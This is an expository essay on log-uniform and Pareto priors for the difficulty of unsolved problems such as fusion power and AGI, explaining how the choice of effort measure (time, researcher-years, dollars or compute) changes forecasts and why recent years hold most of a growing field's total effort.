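# How the choice of effort unit changes inferences from log-uniform difficulty priors

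## Estimating the difficulty of a problem nobody has solved

A log-uniform prior is a starting belief about an unknown quantity that gives every doubling of the quantity the same probability. Forecasters use it for unsolved problems whose difficulty nobody can judge. Under this prior, a solution is as likely to take between 10 and 20 years of work as between 100 and 200. Counting the work in hours instead of years does not change the belief, but counting researchers, dollars or computation instead of time does, and this can change a forecast substantially.

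Nobody has yet produced fusion power that can compete on price. Companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021 for the technology, which is still unproven at commercial scale, according to Marshall (2026), in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*. The head of one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, says its demonstration reactor is about 80% complete, but experts disagree about how soon fusion could reach the market, as Trabish (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*. In 2025 the Fusion Industry Association, the companies' trade body, asked how much more money each would need to bring a first pilot plant online. The answers had a median of $700 million and ranged from $3 million to $12.5 billion, a more than four-thousandfold difference, according to World Nuclear News, in *Access to funding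 remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. Some of that gap must come from differences between the designs. The figures also leave out part of the problem, because a pilot plant is only a step towards an economical one.

Funders have to decide how much to spend on fusion research without a good estimate of what success would cost. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Global Priorities Project, discussed such problems in a 2014 post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He contrasts fusion with giving every child a laptop, which is also hard, but where a planner could estimate the cost fairly well. A government that funds fusion research at one level rather than ten times that level is acting on some view of the odds, even if nobody has written it down. Cotton-Barratt wants that view written down so that people can criticise it. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of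 research*, his guide to the series that grew out of the post, he calls the models quite crude and offers them as a starting point.

### A threshold on a logarithmic scale

Cotton-Barratt supposes that every problem has a fixed *difficulty*, D, which is the total effort needed to solve it. People solve the whole problem when their effort reaches D, and have no partial solution before then. The probabilities describe only what the forecaster believes about D.

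The model is for problems that people need to solve only once and that don't resemble other tasks known to take a certain amount of effort. These are mainly research questions. The model isn't meant for proofreading, because an editor who has done a few hundred pages can predict the effort for the next hundred quite well, even though no two pages are alike. Breaking a research question into parts and timing the first few doesn't help much in estimating the total, since one of the remaining parts may account for nearly all the difficulty.

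Cotton-Barratt suggests that a forecaster does not know D even roughly if there is no number X for which they put more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X. The 30% threshold is adjustable, but as it stands it requires a lot of ignorance. A log-uniform prior meets it only if it spans at least three and a third factors of ten, which makes its highest possible difficulty more than 2,000 times its lowest.

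He then considers the shape of such a belief on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. The curve should be smooth, because a very unsure person has no reason to put a sharp edge anywhere. It should probably have a single peak, unless she has two or more distinct ideas of how the work might go. It cannot be narrow, or it would fail the test. Such a curve is fairly close to flat over a short stretch, and Cotton-Barratt proposes treating it as flat, which makes the belief log-uniform.

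This argument supports the flat shape only as an approximation. A broad bell curve, under which the chance of success per doubling rises towards the middle of the range and then falls, meets the same requirements. Cotton-Barratt chose flatness partly because it makes the algebra easy. He estimated that the error was not much more than a factor of two over the central part of the curve he drew as an illustration.

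He also names cases where the approximation fails because the forecaster knows something about the scale of the problem. If a task includes a predictable chore that requires 1,000 units of effort on top of something unknown, the difficulty can't be below 1,000, and many of the likely values are just above it. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the probability distribution has a spike at 100,000, since nobody would need more effort than that.

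### Chances before and after failure

No belief can be flat over the whole logarithmic scale, because infinitely many doublings with the same probability cannot add up to one. The range needs ends. Call the lowest difficulty that the forecaster allows the *floor*, x, and the highest the *ceiling*, y. The chance of success by the time the total effort reaches z is then the share of the range that lies below z:

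P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a log-uniform prior on difficulty runs from 10 to 100,000 units of effort, a span of four factors of ten. An effort of 1,000 units covers two of those factors, so the chance of success by that point is one half. Each doubling of effort within the range adds ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points. The chance depends only on ratios of effort, so converting all the quantities from years to months doesn't change it.

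Most problems of interest already have a history of failure. If people have spent z without success, and would have recognised a solution had they found one, then D must be greater than z. The forecaster cuts off the part of her belief below z and scales up the rest until it adds to one. In symbols, she divides the probability between z and some later total z', which is ln(z'/z)/ln(y/x), by the probability of everything above z, which is ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). The shared denominator cancels:

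P(D ≤ z' | D > z) = ln(z'/z) / ln(y/z)

The floor has dropped out. Once the work has passed it, the forecaster needs only the effort so far and the ceiling.

In the example, failure up to 1,000 units leaves two factors of ten below the ceiling, and the chance that the next doubling of effort brings success is 15%, twice what it was at the outset. This chance rises to 30% after failure up to 10,000 units and to 100% after 50,000. Each failure makes the forecaster more hopeful about the next doubling because she has ruled out any difficulty above the ceiling. The chance that the next single unit of effort brings success is approximately 1/(z ln(y/z)), where z is the effort spent so far and y is the ceiling. It falls from 1 in 4,600 at 1,000 units to 1 in 23,000 at 10,000, and starts to rise only when the total effort reaches about 37% of the ceiling.

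In a December 2014 follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt argues that a bad guess at the ceiling matters little because the ceiling sits inside a logarithm. This is true far below the ceiling. Raising the ceiling in the example tenfold, to a million units, lowers the chance of success in the doubling after 1,000 units from 15% to 10%. Close to the ceiling, the guess matters much more. The same change lowers the chance for the doubling after 50,000 units from 100% to 23%.

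### A version without a ceiling

The *Pareto distribution* has no ceiling. Its probability thins out at a steady rate as difficulty grows, quickly enough for the total to stay finite. After failure up to z, the chance of success by z' is

P(D ≤ z' | D > z) = 1 − (z/z')^α

The number α is the *shape parameter*. Setting z' = 2z gives the chance of success in the next doubling of effort, 1 − 2^(−α), which doesn't depend on how much effort has already failed. This chance is one half when α = 1 and just under 7% when α = 0.1.

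Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) made a case for this shape in *Predicting AGI*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a program that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can. According to *New Paper*, a notice of their work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they forecast the moment when researchers would know how much further progress AGI needs, which they compared to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. They did not forecast when AGI would arrive.

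One of the three arguments for the Pareto formula is dimensional analysis. Someone who knows only that an amount of effort z has failed to solve the problem can compare a later total z' only with z. The chance of still having failed at z' can then depend only on the ratio r = z'/z, so we can write it as g(r). Failing through a doubling of effort and then a tripling is the same as failing through a sixfold increase, so g(2) × g(3) must equal g(6), and likewise for any other pair of ratios. The smooth functions with this property are powers. Since the chance of continued failure has to shrink as r grows, g(r) = r^(−α) for some positive α, which is the Pareto formula.

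Another argument starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event whose underlying rate is unknown. Suppose success comes at some constant rate per unit of effort. A long run of failure is evidence that the rate is low, and averaging over the rates that remain plausible again produces a Pareto distribution, given a suitable prior over the rates. Fallenstein and Mennen also point to stable distributions, which are the distributions that a sum of many independent quantities can approach. All of these except the bell curve have power-law tails, as the Pareto distribution does.

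None of this determines the value of α. The argument from Laplace's rule gives an α of exactly 1 by assuming that every rate is equally likely at the start. A forecaster who starts by favouring low rates gets a smaller α, and her ignorance gives her no grounds for preferring either starting belief. Cotton-Barratt thought it hard to infer α from first principles and hoped someone might estimate it from a very broad class of solved problems. When a reader commenting on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, he replied that he had not really been defending that distribution and referred the reader to Fallenstein and Mennen.

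The bounded version needs a guess too, namely the ceiling. Cotton-Barratt expected people to find that guess easier, because most of us can form some idea of an amount of effort that would surely be enough, and almost nobody has intuitions about α. For the next unit of effort the two versions agree whenever α = 1/ln(y/z). In the running example, after failure up to 1,000 units, that makes α about 0.22. They then part company as effort grows:

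| Total effort reached, after failure up to 1,000 | Log-uniform, ceiling 100,000 | Pareto, α = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 78% |

The forecaster's choice of version therefore hardly matters for the near future, provided she has matched the two numbers. The guesswork is in matching them. As an illustration, Cotton-Barratt guessed that fusion had a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much on it as it had so far. Spread evenly over the doublings, that is about 7.5% for each.

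### Impossible problems, visible progress and uneven effort

Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long one should expect to practise a spell from the Harry Potter books before it worked. He agreed that he should have mentioned the assumption. His remedy is to calculate the chances as if success were possible, then multiply them by p, the probability that it is. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero, so the resulting chances are too.

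But failure should also lower p, and the bounded version shows by how much. Suppose a forecaster is initially 80% sure that the problem in the example is soluble. A soluble problem would have had a one-half chance of being solved by 1,000 units. If this one hasn't been, her confidence that it is soluble should drop to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, and her chance for the next doubling is 10% rather than 15%. Cotton-Barratt thought people could mostly skip this step by estimating p afresh from what they know today. That is sound advice for a decision made today, but a forecast that looks several doublings ahead has to lower p after each doubling that fails.

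A more serious problem is that people can often see how far off a solution is. In Cotton-Barratt's example, his formula gives an extra $100 for fusion research a small but real chance of solving the problem immediately, though anyone who knows the field can see that it will not. He replies that this barely affects the value of funding research, because most of that value comes from bringing forward a solution that is still some way off. For problems that are plainly out of reach, such as sending people to other stars, he adds a correction factor, θ, which can shrink the estimate to almost nothing. This defence works for a funder but is much weaker for a forecaster who wants the chance of success in the next few years, when visible distance from a solution ought to matter. The all-or-nothing threshold, which Cotton-Barratt concedes is not always a good model, is likewise a bigger problem for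 forecasters than for funders.

People who know the structure of a problem should use that knowledge. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post, builds on the model. A commenter on the post described equal returns per doubling as essentially an ignorance prior and gave the COVID vaccine as a case where that prior should be dropped. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because neither sum would pay for getting doses to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly could have.

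D is a single number, so the model treats all units of effort as interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt admits that resources are not homogeneous but believes, without giving a calculation, that allowing for this would not change the answers by much. His advice in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* (December 2014) suggests that the matter is less simple. He tells users to count unpaid work done in people's spare time, to count a fraction of any work that helps only indirectly, and to give some weight to talent, because doubling a field's budget does not bring in twice as many equally good people. For fusion, he found that about $1.5 billion was being spent each year and raised the figure to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money, based only on his own judgement.

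### Effort counted in what?

An *effort measure* is the quantity that stands for effort, such as calendar years, researcher-years, dollars or compute (the number of arithmetic operations computers perform). A *unit* is only the size of the steps in which we count that quantity. Cotton-Barratt refers to "resources" throughout his first post and later advises counting them in dollars, researcher-years or another convenient unit, as if the choice were one of convenience. Fallenstein and Mennen apply their distribution to time. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report that forecasts AGI, covers time, the number of researchers and compute.

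Fusion companies employ more than 16,000 people and raised almost $4.5 billion in the year to July 2026, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). That year accounts for nearly a third of the money they have raised since 2021 but only about a fifth of the time. A forecaster who gives each doubling of effort the same chance of success therefore has to specify whether effort is measured in dollars, years or some other unit.

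## Which changes of unit leave the prior alone and which do not

Coefficient Giving's AGI report treats a change of unit as trivial if it preserves the ratio of effort between any two periods. Measuring fusion research in months instead of years is trivial by this definition, but measuring it in dollars is not. Trivial changes do not affect a log-uniform prior. Many other changes keep the prior log-uniform but stretch or shrink its range, and the rest produce a prior that is not log-uniform.

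### Multiplying by a fixed number

Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the scale of a problem. One counts effort in years and the other in months. Since neither has any idea of the scale, both should describe their ignorance with the same function, f, where f(E) is the density of probability at difficulty E. They are also thinking about the same problem, so they should give the same probability to the same range of difficulties. A difficulty of E years is cE months, with c = 12, and a short stretch of dE years is c dE months long. Their probabilities for that stretch are f(E) dE and f(cE) c dE, which agree only if

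c · f(cE) = f(E)

for every E. Somebody else might count in days or in centuries, so the equation has to hold for every positive c as well. Setting E = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, and the density must therefore be proportional to 1/E. This is the log-uniform prior, because the area under 1/E between a and b is ln(b/a), which depends only on the ratio of b to a. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, apply the same argument to the rate at which an event happens.

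The interval from 1 to 2 years has an area of ln 2, or about 0.69, under 1/E, and the same area when written as 12 to 24 months. Under a flat density of 1, its area is 1 when effort is measured in years and 12 when measured in months.

The equation requires the two sides to be equal, not just proportional. Proportionality would allow any power of E, including a flat density and the Pareto density, E^(−α−1). A forecaster who uses a Pareto distribution gets her scale from the record of failure, so her probabilities also stay the same when the unit changes from years to months.

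The floor and ceiling of a bounded prior are amounts of effort, and they contain all of the prior's information about the scale of the problem, so the forecaster has to convert them along with everything else. In the earlier example, the difficulty lay between 10 and 100,000 units, and the chance of success by 1,000 units was one half. If those units are years, then in months the range runs from 120 to 1,200,000, the effort is 12,000, and the chance is still ln 100 / ln 10,000, or one half. If she switches to months but leaves the floor at 10 and the ceiling at 100,000, the chance rises to 77%. She has unintentionally lowered the ceiling to about 8,300 years.

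### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Laplace's rule of succession gives different forecasts for different units of time. After S successes in T trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years and must estimate the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. Ada treats the decade as one trial, with an earthquake counting as a success, so she puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3 and the chance of quiet at 2/3. Byron counts ten yearly trials. He multiplies the chances of quiet for each of the next ten years, 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21, and gets 11/21, or 52%. Using monthly trials gives 121/241, just over 50%.

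Ada and Byron disagree because Laplace derived the rule by treating every chance of success per trial, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The first trial then has a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. Before looking at any data, Ada would have given a decade with no successes a chance of 1/2, and Byron 1/11.

Coefficient Giving ran into the same problem when it applied the rule to AGI. The rule gave an 83% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Coefficient Giving addresses this by choosing a probability for a stated period, such as 10% for the first twenty years, and then setting the chance per trial to match.

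Sevilla and Erdil instead cut the past into finer and finer slices. If T years of failure make up N trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N(1 + t/T) + 1) that a further t years will pass without success. As N grows, this approaches

P(no success in a further t | failure for T) = 1/(1 + t/T)

Ada and Byron now both get 1/2. Only the ratio of t to T matters, so they can use any unit of time. The right-hand side equals T/(T + t), which is the Pareto formula with α = 1. Gott's rule gives the same result for the survival of something observed at a random moment. Sevilla and Erdil also derived this formula by imagining that a computer program produces the record. Each candidate program prints k zeros and then ones forever, and they weight it by roughly 1/k², so programs with longer descriptions count for less. After a long run of zeros, the chance of a further run of zeros follows the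 same formula.

The density 1/λ, where λ is the rate of events per year, doesn't yield this formula on its own. After S successes in T years, it gives a chance of (1 + t/T)^(−S) that the next t years will bring no successes. With S = 0 that chance is 1 for every t, so the density implies that an event that hasn't happened yet never will. Sevilla and Erdil call this result absurd and add one imaginary success to the record to avoid it.

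A log-uniform prior on difficulty has the same defect if it has no ceiling. After failure up to any point, the area under 1/E beyond any later point is still infinite, so the chance of success by that later point is zero. Independence from units is therefore not enough to produce a forecast for an unsolved problem. The forecaster also has to choose a ceiling or a number of imaginary successes. Coefficient Giving found by simulation that the number of imaginary successes corresponds to α in a Pareto distribution, so half a success gives α = 0.5.

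The extra success that Laplace's rule adds makes little difference for events that have already happened many times. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more for seven and a half years. Using only the last three such earthquakes, the scale-free prior gave 38% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 24%, and nearly all of that gap comes from the extra success. Using fourteen earthquakes, going back to 1906, the figures were 44% and 40%. The extra success matters more for an unsolved problem, which has no real successes on record.

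The formula is also unreliable early on. Under any Pareto distribution, the chance of success in the next year after one year of failure equals the chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. With α = 1, both chances are one half, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed within two years. Coefficient Giving rejects this equality for AGI, arguing that people could have guessed before they started that the problem was hard.

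### When one measure is a power of another

Suppose that total compute, C, is proportional to a fixed power of total researcher-years, R, so that C = aR^k. Taking logarithms gives

ln C = ln a + k ln R

which is a straight line. An even spread of probability along ln R remains even along ln C, because the line only shifts it by ln a and stretches it by k. A log-uniform prior on R with floor x and ceiling y is therefore a log-uniform prior on C with floor ax^k and ceiling ay^k. The chance of success by any point is also unchanged:

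ln(aR^k / ax^k) / ln(ay^k / ax^k) = k ln(R/x) / (k ln(y/x)) = ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose the range runs from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, k is 5, and the unit of compute makes a equal to 1. The range in compute is then 10^5 to 10^25. At 1,000 researcher-years, compute is 10^15. Both are halfway through their ranges on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success by that point is one half in either unit. But the range spans twenty factors of ten in compute and four in researcher-years, so the first doubling of compute has a 1.5% chance of success, compared with 7.5% for the first doubling of researcher-years.

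A Pareto distribution also remains Pareto when the unit changes from researcher-years to compute, but its shape parameter changes from α to α/k. The chance of continued failure from R to R' is (R/R')^α. Since R/R' equals (C/C')^(1/k), the same chance in terms of compute is (C/C')^(α/k). When k is 5, an α of 0.22 in researcher-years becomes 0.044 in compute.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, relied on this stability under powers when he defended 1/σ as the prior for any quantity σ known only to be positive. Some methods of measuring the charge of an electron give e and others give e², and a physicist who puts a log-uniform prior on one has also put a log-uniform prior on the other. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, a puzzle about whether to spread ignorance over the lengths of cubes or their volumes, also involves a power relation, with k = 3. *Harold Jeffreys's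 Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), a commentary on Jeffreys's textbook, traces his argument to Lhoste in 1923. It objects that other transformations of a positive quantity do not preserve 1/σ, though it grants that powers matter more to a physicist because they have meaningful units. Jeffreys's defence works for e and e², where the exponent is 2 by definition. Compute is not by definition a power of researcher-years, and whether it is one depends on how the two totals have grown.

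Even where the power relation holds, a forecaster can easily contradict herself by choosing the ceiling separately in each unit. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, and she sets the ceiling at 100 times that. The next doubling of researcher-years then has a ln 2 / ln 100, or 15%, chance of success. Compute rises 32-fold during that doubling. If she also sets the compute ceiling at 100 times its current value, because she feels equally ignorant about it, the same event has a chance of ln 32 / ln 100, or 75%. To be consistent, she has to set the compute ceiling at 10^10 times its current value, which brings the chance back to 15%.

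Using the same α for researcher-years and compute also gives conflicting probabilities of success over the same period. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 50% chance of success in the next doubling of researcher-years. Applied to compute, which rises 32-fold over that doubling, the formula gives 31/32, or 97%.

Cotton-Barratt's 30% test for not knowing the difficulty even roughly also depends on the measure. A forecaster whose prior on compute spans four orders of magnitude passes, since no tenfold range holds more than 25% of the probability. With k = 5, her prior on researcher-years spans only 0.8 orders of magnitude, so she claims to know the researcher-years needed to within a factor of about six and fails the test. She passes in both measures only if her range is wide enough in the one that grows more slowly.

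Coefficient Giving avoids the contradiction by assuming that one doubling of total researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as X doublings of the compute used for the largest AI system. To estimate X, it used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. The compute needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years roughly doubled, and Coefficient Giving settled on a central value of 5. X is a judgement about how much each input matters, whereas k describes how fast the two totals grew, so the forecasts in researcher-years and in compute will still differ unless X and k happen to match.

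### Where power relations come from

When two totals grow exponentially at different constant rates, each is proportional to a power of the other. If R grows as e^(gt) and C grows as e^(ht), then C is proportional to R^(h/g). If researcher-years double every ten years and compute doubles every two, then h/g is 5, the value of k in the example.

Technology cost forecasters know this as Sahal's identity. Some of them use Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of cumulative production (the total made so far), and others use a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially with time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that both laws can hold at once if cumulative production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gives the exponent in Wright's law as the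 ratio of the rate at which cost falls to the rate at which cumulative production grows. It confirms the identity on historical data and finds that the two laws explain costs about equally well. Likewise, as long as two inputs to an unsolved problem grow steadily, the record of failure is very weak evidence about which of them the difficulty depends on.

The relation concerns cumulative totals, which take a while to settle into steady growth. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* shows that exponential growth in yearly production leads to exponential growth in the cumulative total, with smaller fluctuations. In a new field, though, the total starts from zero. If yearly effort grows at a continuous rate g, the total after t years is proportional to e^(gt) − 1, and the −1 matters at first. With g at 7% a year, the total is growing at 14% a year after a decade and at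 about 7.2% after fifty years. So a power relation that describes a mature field well can be badly wrong about its first decade or two.

A power relation can also follow from the way research works. Coefficient Giving borrows a model from the economist Charles Jones in which the level of technology, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ r A^φ

Here r is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years. With φ = 0.5, the technological level rises as the square of researcher-years. A forecaster who considers all doublings of the technological level equally likely to produce AGI must therefore consider all doublings of researcher-years equally likely to produce it.

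At φ = 1, each doubling of A takes the same number of researcher-years, so a log-uniform prior on technology becomes a flat prior on R rather than a log-uniform one. Coefficient Giving rejects this case because technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. If φ had been 1, progress would have accelerated. Coefficient Giving also objects to counting each researcher-year equally because, if the field grows exponentially, most of the probability falls in one particular stretch of years. Success after about fifty years might then be much more likely than success after thirty or seventy, which someone deeply unsure of the difficulty has no reason to believe.

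### Effort and the calendar

The same kind of exponential link connects a steadily growing total to calendar time. If E = E₀e^(gt), then ln E = ln E₀ + gt, so equal steps in ln E take equal numbers of years. For a log-uniform prior on E, the chance of success by year t is

(ln E − ln x) / (ln y − ln x) = (t − t_x) / (t_y − t_x)

where t_x and t_y are the years in which the total passes the floor x and the ceiling y. The prior is therefore uniform in calendar time. Before any work has failed, the forecaster gives every year between those dates the same chance of being the one in which success comes.

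A log-uniform prior on calendar time expresses a different belief from one on effort, because it gives equal probability to every doubling of the years since the field began. Suppose total effort doubles every ten years and passes 10 units in year 10, so that it reaches 100,000 in year 143. The table compares the two priors over this range.

| Year of the field | Total effort | Chance of success so far, log-uniform in effort | Chance of success so far, log-uniform in calendar time |
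|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 8% | 26% |
| 43 | 100 | 25% | 55% |
| 76 | 1,000 | 50% | 76% |
| 110 | 10,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 143 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The prior on calendar time puts more probability on early success because the first ten years in the table double the field's age, while the last ten add only a small fraction of a doubling. In terms of effort, it assigns 26% to the doubling from 10 to 20 units, 26% to the next two doublings together, and 26% to the four after that. A forecaster would need a special reason to think that successive doublings of effort become less productive in just this way.

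Log-uniform priors on total effort and on a field's age agree when effort is spent at a constant rate. If the number of researchers never changes, total researcher-years are the number of years multiplied by the size of the workforce, which is a rescaling. Coefficient Giving describes the contrast with exponential growth in terms of trials, each of them a 1% increase in total researcher-years. An exponentially growing field has the same number of trials every year, while a field of constant size has a new trial each time its age rises by 1%. The priors also agree in the intermediate case where a field gains the same number of researchers every year. Total effort then grows roughly as the square of the field's age, so effort doubles about twice each time the age doubles.

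Calendar time also needs a starting date, and moving that date adds a constant to the age of the field, which is not a rescaling. If researchers have worked on a problem for 60 years, the next 60 years are one doubling. If a historian finds relevant work from 40 years before the usual starting date, the field becomes 100 years old, and the same 60 years are only about two thirds of a doubling. Discovering uncounted early effort adds a constant to any other measure too, but if the total has been growing exponentially, the omission is likely to be small compared with everything done since. In calendar time, 40 missing years count as much as 40 recent ones.

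### When growth rates change

Two totals have a power relation only if the ratio of their growth rates stays constant. Suppose total researcher-years double every ten years for a century, while total compute doubles every five years for the first fifty years and every two years after that. A log-uniform prior on researcher-years over that century gives 10% to each decade. Each of the first five decades contains two doublings of compute, with a 5% chance each, and each of the last five contains five doublings, with a 2% chance each. Because the probability per doubling of compute is not constant, the prior is not log-uniform in compute.

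Suppose a forecaster measures effort in compute over the same century, and compute doubles 35 times. A log-uniform prior gives each doubling a probability of 1/35, or just under 3%. Ten of the doublings fall in the first fifty years and 25 in the last fifty, so she puts 71% of her probability in the second half. Her colleague, who counts researcher-years, puts 50% there, although they agree about when the range begins and ends. No conversion of units can remove this difference. A forecaster can check for such a difference by counting the doublings of both measures in two separate periods. If compute doubled five times for each doubling of researcher-years in one period and twice in the other, compute is not a fixed power of researcher-years.

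Breaks like this occur. Coefficient Giving notes that the compute used for the largest AI systems grew for decades because computing became cheaper, then grew faster when companies began to spend much more on it. Future breaks matter too, because a forecast has to extend both measures beyond the present.

One of Coefficient Giving's calculations shows how large the effect can be. It assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100, about 150 years after the field began, and then stays constant. The comparison is a version in which each calendar year has the same unknown chance of success. The two versions are calibrated to match while the growth lasts, and both give a 67% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years. The chance that it takes more than 300 years is 50% when counting calendar years and 60% when counting researcher-years. For more than 10,000 years, the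 chances are 3% and 51%. The results diverge because, after 2100, calendar years still pass at the same rate while each doubling of total researcher-years takes longer than the last.

### Dollars at changing prices

Converting a research budget from dollars to euros at a fixed exchange rate is a rescaling, which leaves a log-uniform prior unchanged. Converting dollars to compute would also be a rescaling if a dollar had always bought the same amount of compute, but according to Coefficient Giving, the price of compute fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. At a steady rate, that is a halving about every 21 months.

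A laboratory that spent $1 million a year on compute throughout that period would have doubled its total spending from $16 million to $32 million between 1972 and 1988, and doubled it again to $64 million by 2020. A log-uniform prior on dollars gives those two intervals the same probability. The laboratory's total compute, with each year's money converted at that year's price, would have risen about 560-fold in the first interval and about 316,000-fold in the second. A log-uniform prior on compute therefore gives the second interval twice the probability of the first. The priors disagree because total dollars grew linearly while total compute grew exponentially, so no power relation connects them.

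If spending also grows exponentially, total compute is again related to total dollars by a power law. Suppose the laboratory's spending doubles every seven years while the price of compute halves every 21 months. In the long run, each doubling of total dollars comes with five doublings of total compute, one from the extra spending and four from the lower price. A range of four orders of magnitude in dollars then corresponds to twenty in compute. Correcting old budgets for inflation, or dividing them by researchers' wages as some economists do, is also a year-by-year conversion, but the price level and wages change far more slowly than the price of compute.

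This agreement between dollars and compute lasts only while spending stays on its usual path. Suppose the laboratory has failed so far, and a donor offers to double its total spending overnight. If two factors of ten in dollars remain below the ceiling, the log-uniform prior on dollars implies a 15% chance that the gift brings success. On the usual path, doubling total dollars takes seven years and raises total compute 32-fold, so the matching prior on compute, which has ten factors of ten left, also gives 15%. But the donor has to buy everything at today's price, so the gift raises total compute only sixfold, and the prior on compute gives a chance of 8%.

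## Why recent years make up most of all the effort ever spent

In a field that grows quickly and steadily, most of the work is recent. If a problem has been studied for seventy years and yearly effort grew by 11% throughout, nearly two thirds of the work took place in the last ten years. Someone who hears only that the problem has resisted seventy years of research may assume that the effort was similar each year.

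### The share of the last k years

Suppose yearly effort has grown by a fraction g every year for a very long time. If people spent f this year, they spent f/(1 + g) last year, f/(1 + g)² the year before, and so on. These amounts add up to

T = f(1 + g)/g

The total effort ever spent is a fixed multiple of the latest year's effort, so the two double equally fast. The total equals about 24 years of work at the present rate if effort grows 4.3% a year, and about ten years if it grows 11%.

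Going back k years makes every term in the sum smaller by a factor of (1 + g)^k, so the total is smaller by that factor too. Work from before that date makes up (1 + g)^(−k) of today's total, which leaves a share for the last k years of

1 − (1 + g)^(−k)

At 4.3% annual growth, the last ten years account for 34% of all effort, and at 11% they account for 65%. For a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year (g = 1.5), the last year accounts for 60% of the total and the last three years for 94%. Half of the total always falls within the latest doubling time, which is about 16 years at 4.3% growth and nine months at 2.5-fold growth.

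Real fields have a beginning, so recent years hold a larger share of the work than the formula gives. For a field that began n years ago, we divide the formula's result by 1 − (1 + g)^(−n). At 4.3% growth, the last ten years then hold 36% of the work in a seventy-year-old field and 60% in a twenty-year-old one. Without growth, they would still hold half the work in the twenty-year-old field.

### How fast research has grown

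The best-known remark about this effect comes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who estimated in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time (passage reproduced by Today in Science History). Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth* reports Price's finding that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century. If the number of scientists doubled every 15 years, 80 to 90% of them would have started work within the previous 35 to 50 years, so Price's estimate is about what the formula predicts.

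The formula contains no date, so the remark stays true as long as the growth lasts. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, gave the same range nearly sixty years later, with the scientific literature doubling every 12 years. Price did not expect such growth to continue indefinitely, because he calculated that in less than a century it would produce more than two scientists for every person.

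*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures American research effort by dividing the country's investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. The measure includes spending on films and music, and it leaves out research in other countries.

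Research effort in a single field can grow faster than the national figure. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity fell 6.8% a year. Chip density kept growing at a steady rate, so the number of researchers must have risen at about the same rate as productivity fell. Coefficient Giving, which uses 4.3% as a benchmark in its AGI forecast, puts the high end for single fields in the same research at 8.6%. It also warns that large fields dominate the national figure. A few large fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could together produce 4.3%, and recent years would then make up a larger share of all effort in most fields than the national figure suggests.

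AI researchers are harder to count. None of the sources that Coefficient Giving reviewed tracked their number over time, so it inferred growth from conference attendance and counts of papers, which suggested anything from 3% to 21% a year. Depending on the rate, between 26% and 85% of all AI research was done in the last ten years. Coefficient Giving prefers 11.4%, the average annual growth in peer-reviewed papers over the twenty years before the 2019 edition of the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field. That figure excludes growth since then, and it overstates the growth in researchers if each of them now publishes more.

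A headcount also leaves out the work that AI systems do for researchers. *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, about half of all their use so far falls in the latest month.

### Money and chips

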